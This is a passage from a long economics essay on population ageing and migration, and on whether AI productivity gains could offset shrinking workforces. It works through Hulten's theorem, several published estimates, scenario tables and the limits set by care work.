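These figures come from the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, which is still the UN Population Division's latest. The next edition is expected in mid-2027, according to Engelman (2026) in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*. The UN projections therefore predate the collapse in US immigration.

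Deaths have exceeded births in the European Union since 2012. CNA's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long-term decline* (2026) reports that the population has nevertheless reached 450.6 million, and the European Commission does not expect it to peak until 2029. By that projection, migration will have delayed the peak by about seventeen years.

### Canada cuts its intake

Canada shows how quickly a government can change how fast its population grows through immigration policy. Its fertility rate was 1.25 in 2024, so nearly all its population growth came from immigration. In October 2024 the government lowered its 2025 target for new permanent residents from 500,000 to 395,000, with further cuts to follow. It also planned to reduce temporary residents, mostly students and workers, to 5 per cent of the population. It expected the population to fall by 0.2 per cent in each of 2025 and 2026,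 then grow by 0.8 per cent in 2027.

Canada's population did fall, although later than planned. Statistics Canada estimated that it shrank by about 76,000 people, or 0.2 per cent, in the third quarter of 2025. The share of temporary residents dropped from 7.3 to 6.8 per cent in those three months.

Canada's population decline, unlike Japan's, is a one-time adjustment. The government still plans to admit 380,000 permanent residents a year, about 0.9 per cent of the population and more than twice CBO's long-run projection for the United States. Once the number of temporary residents stops falling, growth should resume from a lower level. In the meantime, the cut in temporary residents shrinks the workforce proportionally more than the population, because they are mostly young adults. The OECD's projected growth in Canada's working-age population depends on how long governments keep the intake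 high.

### Migrants grow old too

Immigration changes the size of a population more easily than its age structure. A migrant who arrives at 30 has 35 years before turning 65. CBO expects an American aged 65 to live about another 20 years, rising to 22 by 2056. Such a migrant therefore contributes about 1.7 years of working age for every year of old age, compared with the current US ratio of 2.7 people aged 25 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over. A steady inflow of migrants improves that ratio at first, while most are still young, and the gain fades as the early arrivals retire. Their children help, but with fertility below replacement there are too few of them to fully replace their parents.

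CBO's projections illustrate how little a larger population changes the ratio of working-age to older people. The January 2024 outlook, which assumes more immigration and higher fertility, projects 383 million people in the United States in 2054. The January 2026 outlook projects 364 million in 2056. Both project 2.2 people aged 25 to 64 for each person aged 65 or older in those years, though the ratios are rounded and the dates are two years apart.

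Migrants who go home before they retire are an exception, because they add to the workforce but not to the retired population. Temporary work programmes rely on this, which is one reason cutting them harms the workforce.

### Testing replacement migration

Replacement migration is the immigration a country would need to prevent a decline in its total population, its working-age population, or its ratio of working-age people to old people. In *Replacement Migration* (2000), the UN Population Division calculated that Japan would need about 17 million immigrants between 2000 and 2050 to keep its total population constant and over 30 million to keep its population aged 15 to 64 constant. Japan would need more than 500 million to preserve its ratio of working-age people to old people, and South Korea would need about 5 billion, at a time when the world's population was 6 billion.

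The OECD's more recent ratios give a similar result. South Korea is projected to go from 29.3 old people per 100 of working age in 2024 to 84.5 in 2054. To bring the 2054 ratio back to the 2024 level, the country would need 288 people of working age for every 100 it is now expected to have.

| | Extra people aged 20 to 64 needed in 2054, per 100 projected, to restore the 2024 ratio |
|---|---|
| United States | 39 |
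| Japan | 46 |
| OECD average | 69 |
| China | 178 |
| South Korea | 188 |

These people would be in addition to the migration already in the projections, and all of them would have to be of working age in 2054. They would also need support later, when they grew old. If a country admitted 36 million migrants to reach three working-age adults for each old person, it would need 108 million workers to support those migrants at the same ratio once they had all retired. At a fertility rate of 1.5, the migrants' own children would supply about 26 million of those workers.

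Replacement migration can keep a population steady and, in some countries, the workforce too, but it cannot stop ageing at any plausible scale. Brookings' *Demographics and the fiscal challenge* (2026) similarly finds that higher immigration or fertility could change the rise in US federal debt that ageing causes, but "not quickly, and not fully". Longer working lives and higher productivity would have to offset the part of the growth loss that comes from ageing.

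### What migration does to world output

Migration cannot delay the global population peak, because every worker one country gains is one that another loses. The UN projects that the world's population will peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

World output can still rise, because the same person often produces more in a richer country, which has better machines, firms and institutions. Suppose a rich country and a poor country have 10 million workers each, and 1 million move from the poor one to the rich one. Each of them now produces $40,000 a year instead of $10,000.

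| | Output before | Output after | Output per worker before | Output per worker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | $600 billion | $640 billion | $60,000 | $58,182 |
| Poor country | $100 billion | $90 billion | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| World | $700 billion | $730 billion | $35,000 | $36,500 |

World output rises by 4.3 per cent with no more workers than before. Output per worker falls in the rich country, even though nobody there produces less than before, because newcomers initially produce less than the average worker there. This is why CBO says that immigration raises total output but not necessarily output per person. The shortage of workers has moved to the poor country, which would need 11 per cent more output per worker to regain its old GDP.

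Michael Clemens, in *Economics and Emigration* (2011), collected estimates that removing all barriers to migration would raise world output by 50 to 150 per cent. These estimates assume that a large share of people in poor countries would move and that rich countries would stay as productive while absorbing them, which nobody has tested on that scale. The gains from modest migration don't depend on either assumption.

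### Immigrants in research

Migration can also raise productivity, because immigrants do a large share of research in some rich countries. Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022), in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, counted American inventors as immigrants if they received a Social Security number at age 20 or later, since such people had almost certainly come from abroad. These immigrants made up 16 per cent of inventors but produced 23 per cent of patents, and about the same share when weighted by citations or economic value.

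Bernstein and colleagues then looked at inventors who died young, to measure how much their collaborators had depended on them. The collaborators patented less afterwards, and the drop was larger when the dead inventor was an immigrant. Counting this help to others, the economists attribute 36 per cent of American innovation since 1990 to immigrants. That figure depends on a model of how inventors learn from one another, so it is less certain than the 23 per cent. The method also counts people who arrived as children as natives, which understates the immigrant share.

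Immigrants can hold a high share of a country's patents without raising the total, if they take places that natives would have filled. Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle (2010), in *How Much Does Immigration Boost Innovation?*, tested for this by comparing US states between 1940 and 2000. A rise of one percentage point in immigrant college graduates' share of a state's population went with 9 to 18 per cent more patents per head, which suggests that immigrants added to natives' research rather than crowding it out. Immigrants patented at about twice the rate of natives, mainly because a larger share of them held degrees in science and engineering.

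Immigration cuts could therefore shrink the workforce and, after a long delay, slow productivity growth. CBO estimates that net immigration of students and temporary workers fell in 2025 mainly because fewer students came. A student who would have started a doctorate in 2025 might have filed a first patent in the early 2030s, so the loss will not appear in patent counts for years.

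## How much productivity AI adds

Higher productivity has to make up for the lost labour that immigration and later retirement don't replace. A country that loses 1 per cent of its workers a year needs an extra 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year to keep growing as fast as before. Estimates of what AI will add range from less than 0.1 to more than 2 percentage points a year. Most come from the same short formula, and they differ so much because economists put different numbers into it.

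### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how much a cost saving in one part of an economy adds to the whole:

economy-wide TFP gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving there

If an economy spends 2 per cent of its GDP on bookkeeping and new software cuts that cost by a quarter, the software frees labour and equipment worth 0.5 per cent of GDP. Those people and computers can produce something else, so output rises by about 0.5 per cent. Even software that transforms bookkeeping can add little to the economy, because bookkeeping is a small part of it.

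The theorem is accurate only for small changes, in markets where prices reflect costs. A large saving changes what people spend money on. If firms in the example want no more bookkeeping than before, its share of spending falls to about 1.5 per cent, and a second saving of a quarter adds only about 0.4 per cent. If cheaper bookkeeping led firms to buy far more of it, its share would rise and later savings would add more. Whether the share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one product or task can replace another. Economists who model AI often assume a value below 1, which means spending shifts towards the work AI has not made cheaper.

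### Acemoglu's estimate, one input at a time

The best-known application to AI is by Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who later co-wrote the study of birth rates and growth. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024, used four inputs, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists:

- Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 per cent of GDP.
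- Within ten years, firms find it profitable to use AI in 23 per cent of those tasks.
- Where firms use AI, it saves 27 per cent of labour costs.
- Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the cost of those tasks.

Multiplying them gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.53 per cent because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. Even the higher figure would offset only about thirteen months of a 1 per cent annual decline in the workforce.

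Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them with Aghion and Bunel's, first one at a time and then all together.

| Input replaced | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Share of GDP that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 0.20 |
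| Share of that where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| All four | | | 6.8% | 0.68 |

Raising any one of Acemoglu's inputs to its limit still leaves the gain well below the break-even of 0.6 points a year. If AI could affect every task in the economy and his other inputs held, TFP would rise by 3.3 per cent in ten years. If firms used AI in all the tasks it could affect, the gain would be 2.9 per cent, and if AI did its share of the work at no cost, 2.5 per cent. For AI to offset a 1 per cent annual loss of workers within this formula, at least two of his inputs would have to be far too low, or the gains would have to arrive in much less than ten years.

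Smith sees a contradiction between this small estimate and Acemoglu's later work. In 2026 Acemoglu and his co-authors argued that countries with low birth rates had grown faster because scarce workers led to labour-saving technology. The two findings can both be true, because the 2026 study covers all technology over seven decades and the estimate covers only AI over ten years. But together they are a poor guide to the future, because if AI adds only 0.66 per cent, other technology will have to replace nearly all the missing workers.

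### Inputs that AI has overtaken

Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2022 to 2024. The 20 per cent comes from ratings of which tasks language models of GPT-4's generation could help with. The 27 per cent is an average from experiments in which writers and customer-service staff used early chatbots, and the 23 per cent comes from a study of the cost of automating visual tasks.

AI has improved a great deal since then. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent passes a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

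This makes the 27 per cent saving look too low for work of this kind. A chatbot that helps with a draft saves part of a writer's time, but when an agent finishes the project, a person only has to commission and check it. The 20 per cent is probably too low as well, since current agents can do kinds of work that the models of 2023 could not. Running AI has also become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues, cited in a 2026 review by Federal Reserve economists, estimate that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, if AI cost nine times as much as a worker for a task, it would cost the same as the worker two years later, assuming a constant price of computing and no other obstacles.

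The index is a limited guide to the whole economy because it covers only projects that a client can commission and receive by computer. The best agent still fails more than half of them, and a client who has to check every result to find the failures saves less than the pass rate suggests. The economy-wide gain also depends on how many firms hand such work to AI, which the index does not measure. If AI could affect half of GDP and saved half of labour costs there, but firms used it in only 23 per cent of the tasks, the ten-year gain would be 3.1 per cent, or about 0.3 points a year. Adoption would have to reach roughly 45 per cent for AI to offset the shrinking workforce.

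### Later estimates

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, depending on how much work it can do and how quickly firms adopt it. They expect the boost to end once firms have adopted AI, unless AI also takes over the production of new ideas. Almost all the estimates similarly describe a one-time rise in the level of TFP spread over some years, while the workforce keeps shrinking for decades.

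A quarter of OECD countries face losing 30 per cent of their workers by 2060. To make up for that loss, a country needs output per worker to be 43 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, which requires TFP to be about 24 per cent higher. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 6.8 per cent would cover less than a third of that. To close the gap, AI would have to keep improving, and firms would have to keep finding new uses for it, well after the first ten years.

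OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief used a more detailed model, which gives each industry its own exposure to AI and lets workers and spending move between industries. In 2024 they estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The gain is limited partly because, as AI makes some industries' products cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to industries where AI helps little. In 2025 they estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth, equivalent to about 0.24 to 0.8 points of TFP growth. That estimate is for countries with high exposure to AI, so gains should be smaller in countries with fewer jobs in fields such as finance and software.

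In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected a much smaller effect, with AI raising GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and by 3.7 per cent by 2075. The annual gains are largest early on, and in the long run AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The whole 3.7 per cent would offset less than four years of a 1 per cent annual decline in the workforce. CBO also assumes a small effect in its 2026 projections, with AI adding 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in US businesses outside farming over the coming decade.

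Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a person without AI. By these estimates, AI cut the time by about 80 per cent. Using Hulten's theorem and assuming that the whole economy adopted current AI over ten years, the paper estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth. The method overstates the gains because people bring AI the tasks it suits, and the conversations do not record the time they later spend checking and correcting its work. In January 2026, Anthropic adjusted for tasks that Claude fails at, which reduced the estimate to roughly 1 point a year for labour productivity, or 0.6 points for TFP.

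### Three scenarios to 2030

The most recent large study, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute in September, works out what three sets of inputs would mean for the American economy by 2030. It attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. The MIT Stone Center calculated the yearly TFP rates in the table, and the shares of all tasks and the unemployment rates in the last two scenarios come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

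| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where they use it | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI's share of all tasks | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.12 points | 0.51 points | 2.10 points |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
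| Unemployment rate in 2030 | almost unchanged | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one to the forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. In the extreme scenario, annual GDP growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030. These gains come from a full model in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but the simple multiplication gives a similar result, 14.4 per cent in the extreme scenario compared with the model's 13.4. Hulten's theorem therefore seems good enough here, even for a very large change.

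GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in each scenario. When AI takes over tasks from workers, the return on capital rises, investors build more of it, and a larger share of income goes to capital. In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The TFP growth needed to break even falls in proportion to the labour share, so offsetting a 1 per cent annual fall in the workforce would take 0.45 points instead of 0.6. In the substantial scenario, AI adds about 1.3 per cent a year to GDP, enough to offset a 1 per cent annual loss of workers, although its TFP gain of 0.51 points is slightly below the usual break-even of 0.6. Comparing TFP estimates with a fixed 0.6 therefore understates what AI adds to growth if it mostly replaces workers.

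The model leaves out robots and any automation of physical work, which is one reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out the drop in demand if laid-off workers spend less, which would lower output in the extreme scenario.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run.

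If AI accounts for the whole half-point difference from the medium-run forecasts, it adds about 0.3 points a year to TFP growth, or about half the break-even. The respondents were cautious partly because of slow adoption and the ageing population, so the demographic loss may already hide part of the gain they expect from AI.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast GDP growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, 1.8 points above the long-run baseline and equivalent to about 1.1 points of TFP. They forecast this growth even though they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent, with AI causing about half of the drop, or around 10 million lost jobs.

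The economists gave a 61.4 per cent probability, on average, to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, which now looks low. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day. In November 2026, agents were already passing 41.3 per cent of the Remote Labor Index, which covers a broader range of projects that often take longer than a day. But faster progress may not change the economic forecasts much. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

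The general public is more optimistic. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. With the median answers as inputs, their model gives a GDP gain of about 8 per cent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

### What the statistics show in 2026

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, with no increase in hours worked. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4 per cent. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

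Quarterly productivity figures are a poor guide to the effect of AI because they depend on the business cycle. When demand rises, firms first get more from the people they already employ, and output per hour jumps. Early estimates are also unreliable. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, a summary of the first estimate, put the yearly rise 0.3 percentage points below the revised figure. That revision is larger than the yearly effect Acemoglu expects from AI.

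The rise from 1.5 to 2.3 per cent is more informative, since it has lasted almost seven years. But much of it came before firms had generative AI, as ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude from this timing that the recent pickup probably reflects other causes and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is small so far, though they expect large and lasting effects in future. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

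American companies are spending heavily on data centres, and this capital deepening raises output per hour even if TFP does not grow. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, a Chinese news report from July (冯, 2026), the INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov separated the effects of capital deepening and TFP. He found that the labour productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in the early 2026 data.

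Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, gave the same reporter a more favourable estimate, that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. If all of that came after ChatGPT's release, it amounts to about 0.14 points a year, or 0.08 points of TFP, which is close to Acemoglu's forecast. Furman nevertheless expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year. He thinks some firms have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI, most have hardly begun to use it, and perhaps 10 per cent have made significant gains. If the others eventually catch up with that 10 per cent, the aggregate gain could be much larger than today's figures imply.

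A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily.

These figures help explain why the effect is hard to see. Suppose the 16 per cent who use AI daily use it for a quarter of their tasks and save 27 per cent of the labour cost on each. With a labour share of 0.6, Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of 0.16 × 0.25 × 0.27 × 0.6, or about 0.65 per cent since people began using AI. The quarter is a guess, but no plausible value would produce a gain large enough to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity.

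The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than before. Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, because a firm whose competitors also use AI may have to pass its savings on to customers as lower prices.

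Weak effects in 2026 do not rule out strong ones later. Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' model appears after 2027, so today's data are consistent with any of them. But the data do suggest that AI is not yet making up for lost workers on a large scale.

### The estimates against the break-even

The table converts every estimate to TFP growth, using a labour share of 0.6. The last column divides that growth by the break-even of 0.6 points to give the yearly percentage loss of workers that AI would offset for as long as the gain lasted. Offsetting the OECD's average loss of 0.2 per cent a year takes only 0.12 points of TFP growth, which all but the lowest estimates roughly provide. Offsetting South Korea's loss of 1.7 per cent a year takes about 1 point, which only the most optimistic estimates provide.

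| Estimate | As published | TFP growth added, points a year | Multiple of break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP up 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CBO, 2026 | TFP, 0.1 points a year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario, 2026 | TFP up 0.7% by 2030 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Karger and colleagues, median forecast, 2026 | GDP growth 0.5 points above baseline | 0.3 | 0.5 |
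| OECD, 2024 | TFP, 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–1.0 |
| OECD, high-exposure countries, 2025 | Labour productivity, 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.24–0.8 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario, 2026 | TFP up 3.1% by 2030 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Furman, if AI causes the whole rise, 2026 | Labour productivity growth up about 1 point | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, Claude conversations, allowing for failures, 2026 | Labour productivity, about 1 point a year | 0.6 | 1.0 |
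| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | TFP up 6.8% in ten years | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, Claude conversations, first estimate, 2025 | Labour productivity, 1.8 points a year | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress, 2026 | GDP growth 1.8 points above baseline | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario, 2026 | TFP up 13.4% by 2030 | 2.10 | 3.5 |

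## Whether AI can do the work that goes unfilled

Estimates of AI's productivity gains are averages over a whole economy, but labour shortages arise in particular jobs. If AI doubled the output of bank staff while hospitals ran out of nurses, the productivity figures would look strong but the wards would still be short-staffed. An average gain offsets a labour shortage only if AI can do the unfilled jobs or the workers it frees can move into them.

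### Automation and augmentation

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how machines affect each one. A machine can automate a task by taking it over from people, or augment their work by helping them do the task faster or better.

Automation and augmentation can happen within one job. Suppose a care worker in a nursing home spends two hours of an eight-hour shift keeping records, two hours lifting and moving residents, and four hours washing, feeding and talking to them. Software that automates the record-keeping cuts the work to six hours, so the same staff can look after a third more residents. A motorised hoist that halves the lifting time augments the worker and saves another hour, which brings the gain to 60 per cent. Better record-keeping software alone cannot raise the gain above a third, because the other six hours of work remain.

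### How one sector holds back another

The same limit applies to a whole economy, and the elasticity of substitution determines how tight it is. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of two products people buy when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If office services become 10 per cent cheaper relative to care and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy only about 5 per cent more office services relative to care, so a larger share of their spending goes to care. With an elasticity of 1, the shares of spending stay the same. With an elasticity of 0, the two products are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

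Take an economy in which office work and hands-on work each supply half of output, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. If each sector's output starts at 1, total output is

output = 2 ÷ (1/office output + 1/hands-on output)

When AI doubles office productivity, total output rises by a third, from 1 to 2 ÷ (½ + 1), or 1.33. As office productivity rises without limit, 1/office output falls towards zero and total output approaches 2. Unlimited productivity gains in half of the economy therefore cannot more than double output unless workers move to the other half. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the first doubling would raise output by 41 per cent, and further gains could raise it without limit.

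| Productivity in offices | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5, nobody changes sector | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Workers who move, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +41% | +33% | +37% | 9 |
| Rises tenfold | +216% | +82% | +131% | 26 |
| Rises without limit | no limit | +100% | +300% | 50 |

Moving workers matters more as office productivity rises. When office productivity doubles, moving workers adds only four percentage points to the output gain. In the last row, where nearly all the office workers have left for hands-on work, output is twice what it would be if they had stayed. A 1 per cent gain in office productivity raises output by about 0.5 per cent whatever the elasticity and whether or not workers move, as Hulten's theorem predicts.

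The table shows how far output ends up from its original level when the economy loses 20 of its 100 workers, depending on which workers it loses.

| Missing workers | Left in offices | Left in hands-on work | Output without AI | Output if AI doubles office productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from each sector | 40 | 40 | −20% | +7% |
| 20 from offices | 30 | 50 | −25% | +9% |
| 20 from hands-on work | 50 | 30 | −25% | −8% |
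| 20 from hands-on work, then 17 move there from offices | 33 | 47 | −22% | +10% |

In the third row, output ends up 8 per cent lower because the gain from AI comes in the sector that already had enough workers. Based on averages alone, AI would offset the loss exactly, since a fall of a quarter followed by a rise of a third returns output to where it began. If 17 office workers change sector, the same technology more than makes up for the loss.

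### If machines could do every task

At the opposite limit, no work is out of reach. If a machine can replace a worker in any task, output is simply the sum of what machines and workers produce:

output = output per unit of capital × capital + output per worker × workers

Suppose machines can build and run more machines without any help from people. Suppose also that every $100 of machines produces $25 of output a year, 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, and the country invests 30 per cent of its output in new ones. Once machines produce nearly everything, capital and output both grow by 0.30 × 25 − 5, or 2.5 per cent a year. The number of workers does not affect this rate, so a country losing 2 per cent of its workers a year would eventually grow as fast as one losing none.

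Losing workers also reduces output less when they produce a smaller share of it. If workers produce 5 per cent of output instead of 60, losing a tenth of them reduces output by 0.5 per cent instead of 6.

Even if machines could replace every worker, they could sustain growth on their own only if they produced enough to pay for more than their own replacement. If $100 of machines produced $15 a year, a country investing 30 per cent of its output would add $4.50 of machines while $5 wore out. The machines would have to produce more than $16.67 a year for the economy to keep growing through machines alone. Below that, its size would still depend on the number of workers.

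The result also changes if machines are plentiful and can do everything except a few tasks that nothing can substitute for. Those tasks then limit the output of the whole economy. Everyone works on them, so output rises or falls in proportion to the number of workers. Losing 10 per cent of workers reduces output by about 10 per cent, as it would in the long run without AI. Such a country would be far richer than countries are today, but a shrinking workforce would still slow its growth.

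Earlier technologies stayed well short of this limit. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, notes in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that steam engines, electricity and computers raised productivity by giving workers better tools. The BIS thinks AI could go further if it learns to improve itself and create new technology.

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that the economy might not get that far. Automation on this scale would shift output from consumption to investment, and weak consumer demand could reduce the returns that pay for further AI innovation. In the example above, raising growth from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent would require the country to invest 50 per cent of its output, which would cut consumers' initial share from 70 per cent to 50. Consumers would buy less than on the slower path for about seven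 years, a serious delay for an AI developer that needs revenue within a few years. The objection is weaker for developers that sell mainly to other firms, which would be buying more.

### Where AI can replace labour

Between the two limits, the outcome depends on whether AI's abilities match the jobs where workers are scarce. In *Old workers, young machines*, a BIS bulletin published in September 2026, Rees compared industries by the age of their workforces and concluded that they often do not. AI and robots substitute most readily for labour in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Industries with older workforces that employ many people, such as agriculture and health, have less scope for automation. Rees still thinks the technologies could offset the economic effects of an ageing workforce, but how much they do depends on which industries are ageing.

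Industries with older workers need more recruits for their size. If 30 per cent of an industry's workers are within ten years of retirement, it has to replace about 3 per cent of its workforce every year to stay the same size. An industry where 15 per cent are that old needs half as many recruits for its size. On Rees's evidence, machines can most easily do the work of the industries that need fewer recruits.

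Unfilled jobs are less worrying in agriculture than in health care. Tractors and harvesters took over most farm work in rich countries during the twentieth century, and farms now employ a small share of workers there. Countries can also import food, but hospitals need nurses on site.

The OECD reached a similar ranking by comparing occupations instead of industries. It scored current AI on nine cognitive, social and physical domains, then measured the gap between those scores and what each occupation requires. A small gap means AI is close to being able to do the job. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the gap is smallest in office and administrative support, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The gaps are larger in occupations that depend on judgement, social interaction or physical work that varies from case to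 case.

Exposure therefore depends on more than whether a job is done at a desk or by hand. Factory and kitchen jobs rank near the top because much of their physical work is standardised, whereas a nurse turns a frail patient in bed differently each time. The OECD stresses that its measure shows potential exposure and does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and how firms organise work.

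Data from North Carolina support part of Rees's claim. The state's commerce department found that young workers hold an unusually large share of jobs in the industries most exposed to automation. Many of those jobs require little formal education, so these workers are a different group from young bank staff.

Across countries, AI's abilities fit the shortages better. *Disruption without Dividend*, a working paper from the International Labour Organization, finds that developing economies are less exposed to automation by generative AI than advanced ones because people there do different kinds of jobs, though AI could augment about as many tasks in both. Most countries whose workforce is already shrinking are rich, so they have more of the jobs that AI can take over.

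### Exposure by age

Comparing individual workers by age gives a more hopeful result than comparing industries by age. In the OECD paper *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, André and Schief (2026) use the organisation's survey of adult skills to estimate how exposed people of different ages are to AI. Exposure to automation and augmentation combined is highest in the middle of working life and lower among the young and the old. The pattern is weaker between people with similar education and jobs in the same country, so part of it reflects the occupations that each generation entered.

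Exposure to automation alone is highest among young workers and falls quickly with age. André and Schief attribute this to experience, which tends to make AI more useful to workers rather than a replacement for them. For example, AI might replace a trainee lawyer whose job is to draft contracts, but a lawyer with thirty years of practice can judge whether the drafts are sound.

This result partly supports the claim that AI can offset a shrinking workforce. Workforces shrink mainly because fewer young people start work, and AI seems best at the tasks that young people do. For example, a law firm that cannot find trainees may need very few of them. The result is compatible with Rees's, because a country can be short of young people overall while its worst shortages are in hospitals and on farms, where older staff are retiring and AI cannot do their work.

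Trainees become experienced by doing simple tasks, however, so a law firm that uses AI for those tasks and stops hiring trainees will have fewer experienced lawyers in twenty years. The firm will only have postponed its shortage unless AI can do experienced lawyers' work by then.

### Care work

Care for old people is the hardest case, because ageing raises demand for care while reducing the number of people who can provide it. A Cato Institute brief on robots in nursing homes reports persistent staff shortages and high turnover in many countries. *The Use of Robotic Technology in the Healthcare of People*, a review of robots in the care of people over 65, cites an estimate that healthcare services will need twice as many staff by 2060.

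The OECD projects that Japan will have 46 per cent more old people per working-age adult in 2054 than in 2024. If the share of working-age adults employed in care stayed the same, care workers' productivity would have to grow by about 1.25 per cent a year to provide the same care per old person. South Korea's ratio is projected to nearly triple over the same period, which would require growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. If productivity grew more slowly, care would have to take workers from the rest of the economy. These rough estimates are probably too low, because people over 80 need more care than people of 65 and make up a rising share of the old.

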